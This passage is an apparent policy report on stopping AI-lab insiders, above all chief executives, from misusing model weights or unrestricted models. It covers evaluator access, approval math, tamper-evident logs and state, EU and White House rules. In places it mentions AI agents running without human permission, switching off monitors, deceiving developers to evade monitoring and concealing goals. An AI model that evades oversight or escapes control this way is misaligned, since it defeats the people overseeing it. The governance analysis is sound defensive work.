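In a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Greenblatt under contract, spent six days on site, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They took no payment from OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that the inquiry's scope caused disagreement inside the company. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property, while Korbak worried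 that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

| Arrangement | Evaluators and time | Access | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| OpenAI's pilot, July to August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents, monitor settings and interviews | Only the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July | Broad summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
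| Hugging Face inquiry, summer 2026 | Three people, six days on site | Logs of the agents' activity | OpenAI limited the scope to protect its intellectual property | METR published a report on 26 August |

Anthropic's terms for publication are better, because METR can at least warn readers when a redaction hides something important. It is less clear which company allowed deeper technical access, since OpenAI's evaluators could read the code and configuration of the system they were testing.

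Both companies also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR responded with proposals that included private interviews with staff and openness about what a company had withheld. These arrangements all focus on how AI models behave, so an evaluator could do the job well without ever asking which executives can use an unrestricted model.

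### What secrecy did in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir that each person should know what the job required and nothing else. Even so, the project had several Soviet spies. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had been passing on secrets from Britain's bomb research since 1941. He arrived in the United States with a British team in late 1943, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy.

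At first, compartmentalisation limited what Fuchs could take. In New York he worked on one method of enriching uranium. He told British investigators in 1950 that he had understood the full scale of the American project only after moving in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

Los Alamos was more open than the project's other sites because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to discuss problems across groups. This openness probably helped Fuchs, but compartmentalisation can't hide a secret from someone who needs it for work, and Fuchs's most valuable secret came from his own work. He did calculations for the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it.

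The Americans identified Fuchs only in 1949, after codebreakers had read old Soviet messages, and he confessed the following January. Two other men at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

Safety staff at AI labs need broad access, which also makes them attractive to foreign intelligence services. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, had this kind of access at the uranium works in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where his job monitoring radiation gave him a reason to visit buildings that most workers never entered.

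Secrecy was more effective at preventing oversight. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in military spending, asked about a huge plant at Hanford, Washington. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for.

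Compartments also caused a safety problem at Oak Ridge, which the physicist Richard Feynman described years later in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers handling uranium dissolved in water. The army had not wanted to explain how the bomb worked, so the workers didn't know that water slows neutrons and lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a dangerous chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the danger. The army gave way, and the engineers changed the plant. This is Feynman's own recollection, but it shows that a safety team can identify a risk precisely and still be unable to fix it while the people doing the work are kept ignorant of it.

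The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for AI companies. It was a wartime government programme, and President Roosevelt and Stimson knew what Groves was building and could have replaced him. A company's directors can also replace its chief executive, but they may know far less about what the company is building.

### How to keep overseers informed

An overseer doesn't need to understand a model's design to ask who can use it. A lab could keep a register of the purpose, members, approver and computing use of every closed project, leaving out its methods. The heads of safety and security and at least one outside director would have access to the full register.

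An executive might leave a project off the register, so overseers should also compare the company's total computer use with the total for registered projects. If the company's computers ran for 10 million chip-hours in a month and the registered projects account for 9.2 million, somebody has to explain the other 800,000. Truman's committee found Hanford in a similar way, by asking about money.

The US Defense Department must report its most secret programmes to the congressional committees that oversee defence. For an especially sensitive programme, the secretary of defense can limit the report to the senior member of each party on those committees, but can't withhold it from everyone.

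Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries about their internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They want companies to disclose roughly how many employees can use each model and how senior those employees are. An evaluator who received this information regularly could notice if access was narrowing to a few executives.

METR's work shows that an evaluator can publish useful conclusions without revealing the confidential evidence behind them. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on unpublished evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also drew on information the participating companies shared. It concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity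 to start running without human knowledge or permission.

Model architecture is harder to handle this way, because the design itself may be the source of the danger. Evaluators could give every project the same written questions, such as whether a new design makes the model's reasoning harder to read. An employee who has full access but doesn't report to the project's leader would check the answers. If the evaluators were still unsatisfied, an outside director could decide whether to show them the design.

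Employees also need to know whom they may talk to. OpenAI could have avoided part of its dispute with Korbak if it had named the approved contacts at METR and given him a messaging system that kept a record. But an employee who wants to report an executive may not trust a system that the executive can read, so evaluators also need to interview staff in private, as METR proposed.

Confidential investigations need similar treatment. In Kastner's story, a director who received a list of every permission granted for the chief executive's supposed investigation could have seen what those permissions allowed in combination.

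All of this gives spies more people to recruit, and Koval shows the risk is real. A lab can reduce it by having overseers read sensitive records on company computers that stay on site, as OpenAI did in its pilot, and by not allowing them to copy model weights.

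## Which internal controls would bind an executive as well as an employee?

A chief executive can ask the people who run a security control to make an exception, or replace them if they refuse. A control is therefore more likely to hold if it depends on somebody whose job the executive doesn't control. That could be an approver from outside the executive's staff, a security chief whom only the board can dismiss, or an outsider who holds proof of what the logs contained. Most of these would take a lab little time. The labs have said little publicly about which ones apply to their leaders.

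Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make their security "robust against senior executives". That goes further than RAND's SL3, under which a senior executive is one of the people who approve copies of the weights. In a note to its scenario about a power-hungry chief executive, AI Futures Project similarly says that at a company with better security, least privilege would have applied to him too, and more people would have had to approve his access.

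### Least privilege and expiring access

A chief executive needs to know how the next model is progressing but has no regular need to copy its weights or edit its training data. Under least privilege, the executive's account could open reports and test results, and any request for more access would go through the same procedure as an engineer's.

An honest executive has good reasons to want controls that limit their own access. Such controls greatly reduce what someone can get by stealing the executive's password or taking over an AI assistant running on the executive's account. At SL5, RAND recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior staff, to make them harder to threaten or extort. An executive who can't open the weights also has less to give a blackmailer.

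A rule that limits an executive's access fails if an administrator who reports to the executive can restore the old permissions on request. Someone outside a senior person's staff should therefore have to approve any change to that person's access, and the system should notify a director automatically.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend just-in-time access for administrators. An administrator gives a specific reason, such as a repair ticket, and receives a permission that the system removes after a set period. Suppose an executive needs a permission for two hours a month. If it never expires, the executive or a thief could misuse it in any of the month's roughly 730 hours. Just-in-time access would cut that time by more than 99 per cent. It also removes permissions a founder has forgotten about, so nobody has to ask the founder to give them up.

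Expiring access permissions are a weaker control against an executive who invents a reason for access and finds a subordinate to accept it. For real emergencies, a lab could let an executive into a system immediately, as long as the permission ends within hours and someone outside the executive's staff is alerted.

### Why independence matters more than the number of signatures

Suppose a lab requires two approvals to copy a model's weights and has ten approvers. Each approver has a 20 per cent chance of accepting an improper request from an executive, independently of the others. If the system picks two approvers at random, both accept 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

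Now suppose the executive may ask all ten and needs any two to agree. The request fails only if nobody agrees or exactly one person does, so the chance that it passes is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

This 62 per cent acceptance rate is much worse than the 20 per cent rate for a single approver picked at random.

Finally, suppose all ten approvers answer to one boss and either all give way or all refuse. If they give way 20 per cent of the time, the request passes 20 per cent of the time, no matter how many signatures the lab requires.

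| Signatures required | System picks approvers at random | Executive may ask all ten | All ten yield together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 62% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 32% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% | 20% |

If an executive can seek signatures from every approver, requiring five gives about as much protection against improper requests as requiring two from approvers chosen at random. If the approvers all give in or all refuse together, requiring more of their signatures adds no protection. If such a group approves 20 per cent of improper requests, also requiring the signature of an outsider who independently approves 20 per cent cuts the chance of approval to 4 per cent.

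Real approvers probably fall in between. If they yield or refuse together on half of all requests and decide independently on the other half, two signatures let 12 per cent of improper requests through. Adding more signatures from the same staff cannot bring that below 10 per cent.

These probabilities are invented, but they suggest rules for a real system. The system should choose the approvers, and at least one should work outside the executive's chain of command. A refusal should stay on the record for later approvers to see. Otherwise, an executive could withdraw a refused request and submit it to a new random pair. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 34 per cent.

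At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that several people can see it and block it. RAND is concerned about an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and approves a malicious change overnight. The delay would also help against an executive who presses two tired employees for quick approval. Waiting a day for each change is tolerable if the code rarely changes, but disruptive if AI agents are constantly rewriting it.

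A lab can also build the approval rule into its encryption. Threshold cryptography divides a secret key so that using it requires, for example, any three of five people, and an administrator can't bypass this by editing a list of approvers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this technique at the third of their five levels. At SL5, RAND also rules out any way of recovering a lost key, even for people who would normally have the authority to request it. That would bind a chief executive as firmly as anyone else, but the lab could lose the model if it lost the key.

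### Separating the stages of development

Davidson and colleagues want different teams to control different stages of a model's development, and they want those teams to stay human even after AI can do all the work. This would make it harder for one engineer, or one team's manager, to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

Dividing a model's development among separate teams does less to stop a chief executive who manages all of them than to stop an employee. At least one team needs to report to someone else, and testing is a sensible choice because testers can still catch an alteration that every earlier team has missed or agreed to. The head of testing could report to a committee of the board and have the right to inspect the training data.

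The same paper recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing the fingerprint in several safe places. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so regular comparisons would reveal it. The check takes little effort, but it can't detect a loyalty trained into the model before the first fingerprint.

Time away from the job can also reveal misconduct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list mandatory holidays and job rotation among their stricter measures, because irregularities may surface when the person who normally runs a system is absent. A lab could apply this to executives by having a deputy take over each executive's approvals for two weeks a year and suspending the executive's AI agents during that time.

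### Logs and a security chief that the executive can't control

The linked fingerprints in a tamper-evident log expose a careless edit, but someone who controls the whole log can change an old entry and recalculate every later fingerprint so that the log still looks consistent.

An outside custodian can prevent secret changes to the log by storing its latest fingerprint every hour. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the company's research, and a rewritten log would no longer match it. An audit firm could serve as the custodian, as long as the chief executive can't end its contract alone.

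The custodian can't verify events that the log never recorded. In the scenario from AI Futures Project, the executive's AI agents need some monitors and logging systems switched off temporarily. If a log automatically adds an entry every minute, a gap would show that somebody had stopped it. Someone still has to notice the gap and have the authority to ask about it.

A security chief who reports to the board could apply controls to executives as well as employees. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have a real veto over product, network and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even when the company has strong commercial reasons for them. Such a veto means little if the chief executive sets the security chief's pay. Directors would appoint the security chief and meet them without other executives present. Internal auditors at many large companies already report to a board committee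 like this.

This would be a significant change at a company like OpenAI if its president and chief information security officer make many of the daily security decisions, as employees told The New York Times. It would help less at a company whose founder can replace the directors. A security chief with broad access could also do serious damage as an insider, so they should be unable to approve their own requests or edit the logs.

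### Limits on what the models will do

An executive with an unrestricted model may not need human accomplices. Davidson and colleagues suggest letting people use such models only through an interface that records and monitors every request, or only with several people's permission. They also raise the option of not training unrestricted models at all. The AI Futures Project suggests that all sufficiently powerful models may need to follow the company's rules of behaviour, including models used only inside the company.

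A complete ban would make safety testing harder. A lab could instead give a few named testers temporary access and record everything they ask. RAND's SL3 already rules out any separate interface that lets people use a sufficiently capable model without the usual monitoring, which would include an unmonitored copy for the chief executive.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is harder to control. Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and warn that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. They suggest requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power. That would help against an elaborate secret loyalty, but removing a model's refusals may take too little computing power to trigger the extra checks.

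They also want companies to train models to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant secret loyalties. Models should also refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. These refusals would matter most against an executive who relies on a model for the technical work, like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

But honest researchers make similar requests. Someone studying how to detect secret loyalties may need to create one, and a security engineer may need to test whether a monitor can fail. Davidson and colleagues propose allowing such work but recording it and checking it later against the person's official duties. Alternatively, the model could wait until several people have signed off. Either control would work against an executive only if the executive doesn't choose the people who review or approve the work.

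### What the controls would cost

| Control | Whom it mainly stops | Who could switch it off | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | People acting on impulse; thieves using an executive's account | Administrators who set permissions | Small for executives, who rarely need the access |
| Expiring access | People with old or forgotten permissions | Whoever sets the time limits | Minutes per request |
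| Multi-party authorization | Lone insiders; executives too, if one approver is independent | Whoever controls the approver list or the software | Hours, or a day with a waiting period |
| Separation of duties | A single engineer or team | The chief executive, unless one team has another boss | Delays whenever work passes between teams |
| Logs with an outside custodian | People who fear discovery | The board, or anyone who can end the contract | Almost none |
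| Security chief under the board | Executives who would otherwise overrule security | A majority of directors, or owners who can replace them | Depends on how often the chief blocks a decision |
| Limits on unrestricted models | People who can't retrain a model themselves | Whoever grants access or can fine-tune without review | Some delay for safety testers |
| Models that refuse to help | Executives without technical accomplices | Anyone able to retrain the model | Wrong refusals for security and safety researchers |

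The costs in this table are estimates. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether strict controls were worth the expense. Those who wanted the controls generally accepted that they were expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted that the threat was real.

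That disagreement was mostly about measures that disrupt everyone's work, such as travel restrictions and sealed research facilities. Stricter rules for a few executives would affect far fewer people. The main exceptions are controls on code changes and fine-tuning, which researchers would deal with every day.

### Screening, departures and staff support

Established insider-risk programmes also try to spot problems before anyone misuses their access. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. Those colleagues described what they had seen after learning the outcome, so the figure may overstate how clear the signs were at the time.

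At SL4, RAND recommends that people with direct access to the weights go through a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. It would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It says nobody knows how well these tests predict misconduct, but that at least some kinds deter it.

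When employees leave, a company should promptly close their accounts, recover its devices and confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data in their personal accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place these steps at their second level, well before elaborate defences against spies. Their experts thought that even amateur attackers could exploit the risks left by former employees. A departing founder should go through the same process, which should include removing any AI agents that still run with the founder's permissions.

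Supporting staff can prevent some insider threats. The Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, from Carnegie Mellon University, encourages employers to treat employees well in addition to monitoring them, since resentment can motivate an insider. Support also weakens blackmail, which relies on the employee being too afraid to confess. RAND recommends making lost devices easy to report without blame, and a lab could treat early confessions similarly.

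Reporting and screening programmes work less well for executives. An employee can report a colleague's odd behaviour to a manager, but an executive's assistant needs to be able to report concerns to a board member or someone outside the company. The board should also arrange the executive's screening, because a screening team is unlikely to fail its own boss.

### Suspicion by nationality

A lab may focus on employees from China or Saudi Arabia because some of the best-known insider cases at technology companies involve alleged or proven links to those countries. Suppose 600 of a lab's 2,000 employees come from countries it considers risky, and foreign governments have recruited three employees, two of them among the 600. If the lab investigates all 600, it puts 598 innocent people under suspicion and misses the third spy.

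In this invented case, an employee from one of those countries is more than four times as likely to be a spy as one of the other 1,400. Even so, more than 99 per cent of the suspects are innocent. Some may leave, and others may hesitate to report an approach from a foreign government because they expect the lab to blame them.

The US Justice Department had a similar problem with its China Initiative, which it launched in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. The department ended the programme in 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, acknowledged that the initiative had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

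Screening by nationality would also have missed some of the most damaging spies. Ana Montes was American, and so was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and said he did it for money.

But a lab can't ignore foreign pressure altogether. RAND points to reports that China threatens exiles abroad and that Russia has threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless the officers spied for it. Some employees are more exposed to such threats because of where their relatives live. A lab could offer these employees confidential help without treating them as suspects. It could base its screening on what each person can access, which would put executives among the first people screened.

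### What the labs have confirmed about their own leaders

Anthropic has come closest to confirming a control that binds executives as well as employees. It has announced that access to its model weights requires approval from two people, and a rule in that form would cover its executives. But the announcement doesn't specify who can change the list of approvers, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic has also recommended that labs guard even against their chief executives, but that recommendation doesn't describe its own controls.

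OpenAI has said that it reduced standing privileges and is looking for accounts with too much access, but it has not said whether this includes its leaders' accounts. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND's security levels but does not name a control that applies to the company's chief executive. Both companies may have controls that bind their leaders and prefer not to describe them.

Labs could disclose the essentials of their internal controls without helping an attacker. For example, a lab could state whether its chief executive, acting alone, can copy the model weights, whether anyone can use an unrestricted model without leaving a record, and who can dismiss the head of security.

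Testing the controls would be more convincing than a statement that they work. Davidson and colleagues want a team of testers to try to reach unrestricted models and plant secret loyalties under conditions as realistic as possible. At SL3, RAND recommends giving outside testers an employee's login. The board could test whether the controls bind an executive by giving the testers the chief executive's permissions and letting them make requests in the chief executive's name.

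### Could a determined leader remove the controls?

A chief executive who wants to misuse a model could first dismiss the security chief, fill the board with allies and rewrite the rules. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a real risk that a powerful leader will remove many of the safeguards they recommend.

An executive can't remove some controls alone, such as government oversight and contract terms that software enforces. Other controls become harder to remove if they cause little delay and the company has explained why they exist, because the executive then needs a plausible reason to remove them. Some executives may also never consider misusing their position if the controls deny them an easy opportunity.

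Having to give a plausible reason for removing a control restrains an executive only if someone can reject a bad reason. In a race with a competitor, staff may accept "this is slowing us down." A lab could make removal harder by requiring 30 days' notice to the board and the outside custodian before anyone weakens a control on executives. The board would then have time to intervene, though a board full of the executive's allies might not want to.

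Davidson and colleagues also argue that leaders have a reason to agree to strong safeguards now, while none of them knows who will end up with the most power. A chief executive might accept limits if competitors accept the same ones, but has less reason to do so after gaining a large lead.

The controls also have to start early enough. AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone at frontier AI companies by the time AI systems can conceal their goals and pass them on to their successors. After that, revoking an executive's permissions may be too late.

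## What can laws, audits and whistleblower rights add?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from their own staff. New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. None of these laws sets a minimum standard, and in California and Illinois a company doesn't have to report a stolen model unless somebody gets hurt. An executive who quietly gives themselves more access probably breaks no AI law unless the company has promised in writing to prevent it. The laws help most by protecting employees who report a broken promise and, in Illinois, by requiring a yearly outside audit.

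### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models.

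Delaney and colleagues point out that the plan doesn't have to meet a minimum standard, so a company could comply by honestly describing weak protection. The required topics don't include algorithmic secrets. It is also unclear whether "unreleased" weights include those of a model that the public can use online but not download.

Once published, though, the framework binds the company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough for the requirement to apply, so avoiding a fine would rarely be enough to justify an expensive security control. Publicity may matter more, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a chief executive to weaken a written rule in secret.

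Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Stealing or altering weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a frontier model to a foreign government and no death or injury resulted, this rule would not require the company to tell California.

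A secret loyalty might fall under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would also have to involve the model helping to make a weapon, such as a biological one, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A model that helped its developer's chief executive win political influence might do none of these.

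New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to SB 53's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same maximum fines and also allows 72 hours. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but companies have until January 2028 to publish a framework and begin audits. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement naming their owners, including, for a private company, anyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. This could help outsiders work out who can replace the directors supervising the chief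 executive.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard. The main duties are similar enough that a company could write one framework for all three, and the largest difference is the audit.

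### What an Illinois auditor could find

Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit as a move from trusting companies' own reports to checking them independently. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer will hire an auditor each year that has experience of using experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

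The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Much of the audit tests whether the company has followed its own framework. An auditor can look for copies of weights made with only one approval if the framework requires two, but may have little to test if it requires only "appropriate access controls". The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. A diligent auditor could therefore ask whether the security chief can refuse the chief executive, but the law doesn't specifically require the auditor to list executives'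 permissions.

An audit could improve behaviour before it finds anything. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect to be audited. But with annual audits, an executive who gathers permissions just after one could keep them for most of a year before the next. Unannounced monthly checks of permission changes would shorten the gap, but Illinois doesn't require them.

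### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

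The safety and security chapter deals with insiders more directly than the state laws do. Signatories agree to run background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. They also agree to describe to the European AI Office all their security measures and how they use each model to develop or test others.

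Delaney and colleagues note that reporting deadlines under the Code run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. Signatories have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft of weights, whether or not the theft has injured anyone. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the largest single fine in Illinois.

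The Code is still better suited to catching ordinary employees than a chief executive. A background check is unlikely to reveal much about a founder who has run the company for years, and the company writes the description of its own security.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal team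 and the outside auditor.

For insider threats, the committee is the most promising part. If auditors report to it directly, a chief executive has less chance to filter bad news before directors hear it. But the Accord covers how models behave, such as whether they hack other systems. None of its four commitments mentions dishonest staff or stolen weights, so a company could fulfil them all without anyone checking what its chief executive can access.

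The Accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another pays for a narrow review by the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business. However, Illinois's law shows that legislators can write rules of this kind.

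The administration has since added dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes Trump describing the approach as "self-policing". No penalty has been announced for companies that miss these dates.

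### A stolen model and an overpowered executive

If an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them, prosecutors can charge the engineer with stealing trade secrets, as they charged Linwei Ding, but only after they learn about the theft. The AI laws regulate the company instead, and their reporting deadlines start only when the company discovers the theft. Google took about nineteen months to find Ding's first upload, so even with a 72-hour deadline, the state could learn about a theft more than a year after it happened.

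Suppose a chief executive tells an administrator to add the executive's assistant to the list of people who approve copies of the weights. SB 53's clause on weights covers "unauthorized" transfers, and the company decides who has authorisation. If the company has promised in its framework that nobody can get a copy approved by their own staff, the executive has made it break that promise, and the attorney general could act. With a vaguer framework, the same order might be legal. Specific promises therefore expose companies to fines, which gives them a reason to write vague ones.

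| Instrument | Who outside management might learn of stolen weights | Who might learn of the executive's access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state, within 15 days of discovery, if someone is hurt | The state, if an employee reports a broken framework | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The state, probably under similar conditions but within 72 hours | The state, if someone reports it | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
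| Illinois SB 315 | The state, within 72 hours, if someone is hurt; otherwise perhaps an auditor, within about a year | An auditor, within about a year, if the audit looks at executives' permissions | Publish the findings; seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | The AI Office, within five days of discovery | The AI Office, if it asks the right question | Demand documents, impose fines or restrict the model in the EU |
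| White House Accord | The board committee, with no deadline | The board committee, if an auditor looks | Press for repairs; ask the full board to dismiss the executive |

California and Illinois also require companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An honest summary might mention a theft or an executive's unusual access, but the companies write the summaries themselves. Three months could also be too long to wait. In Alex Kastner's story, a power-hungry chief executive collects some of his permissions within a month.

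The administrator who carries out the order knows about it immediately. Unless someone monitors permission changes on the board's behalf, the chance of catching the executive early depends mostly on whether that administrator can safely tell anyone.

### How whistleblower protection works

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher or a security officer would probably qualify, but an administrator who handles passwords might not. A contractor would not.

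The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An administrator would struggle to show that one change to a list of approvers endangers 50 lives. She would have a much stronger case if the company had broken a promise in its published framework. Employees outside the special definition can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but they have less protection when they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

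In California, covered employees can take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists. It also omits outside evaluators such as METR, although OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged disclosures to an outside safety organisation. Illinois has almost the same list but adds the state's emergency management agency.

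If the company fires a covered employee in California, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons, and it must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. The Illinois act doesn't include these rules on proof and fees, but it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place.

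Large developers in both states must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. That exclusion would help against a dishonest chief executive, but the people running the channel may still work for him. Anonymity is also weak in a closed project, because if only five people knew about an order, the executive can guess who reported it.

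### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An employee who reports misconduct may need to hand over confidential documents as proof. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The administrator could give California's attorney general the log that shows the executive's order under this protection. The act wouldn't protect the administrator for posting the log on X, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get evidence.

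If an executive creates a serious danger without breaking any law, SB 53 may protect a covered employee from dismissal for reporting it, but the federal exception for trade secrets might not apply. A cautious employee would talk to a lawyer, which the federal act allows, before copying anything.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would close some of these gaps. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also protect reports to Congress and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

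### The case against more outside access

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* reports that some industry groups object to mandatory audits. One strong objection is that each auditor or official who sees a lab's secrets is another person a spy could recruit. An audit firm may also work for several labs, so a thief who broke into it could steal secrets from all of them.

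Illinois's rules on reading documents at the company remove much of the risk that an audit will leak secrets, because a thief can't steal files from an auditor who doesn't have them. The auditor will still remember what she read, but she needs only the list of permissions and the record of changes to it to find out whether a chief executive can copy a model alone.

Delaney and colleagues warn that publishing a company's defences against insiders would show a dishonest employee how to avoid them. They recommend sending regulators a confidential annex with details such as how staff are vetted, past security violations and how many people have each level of access. The public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, but at least someone outside the company could ask why an executive had so much access.

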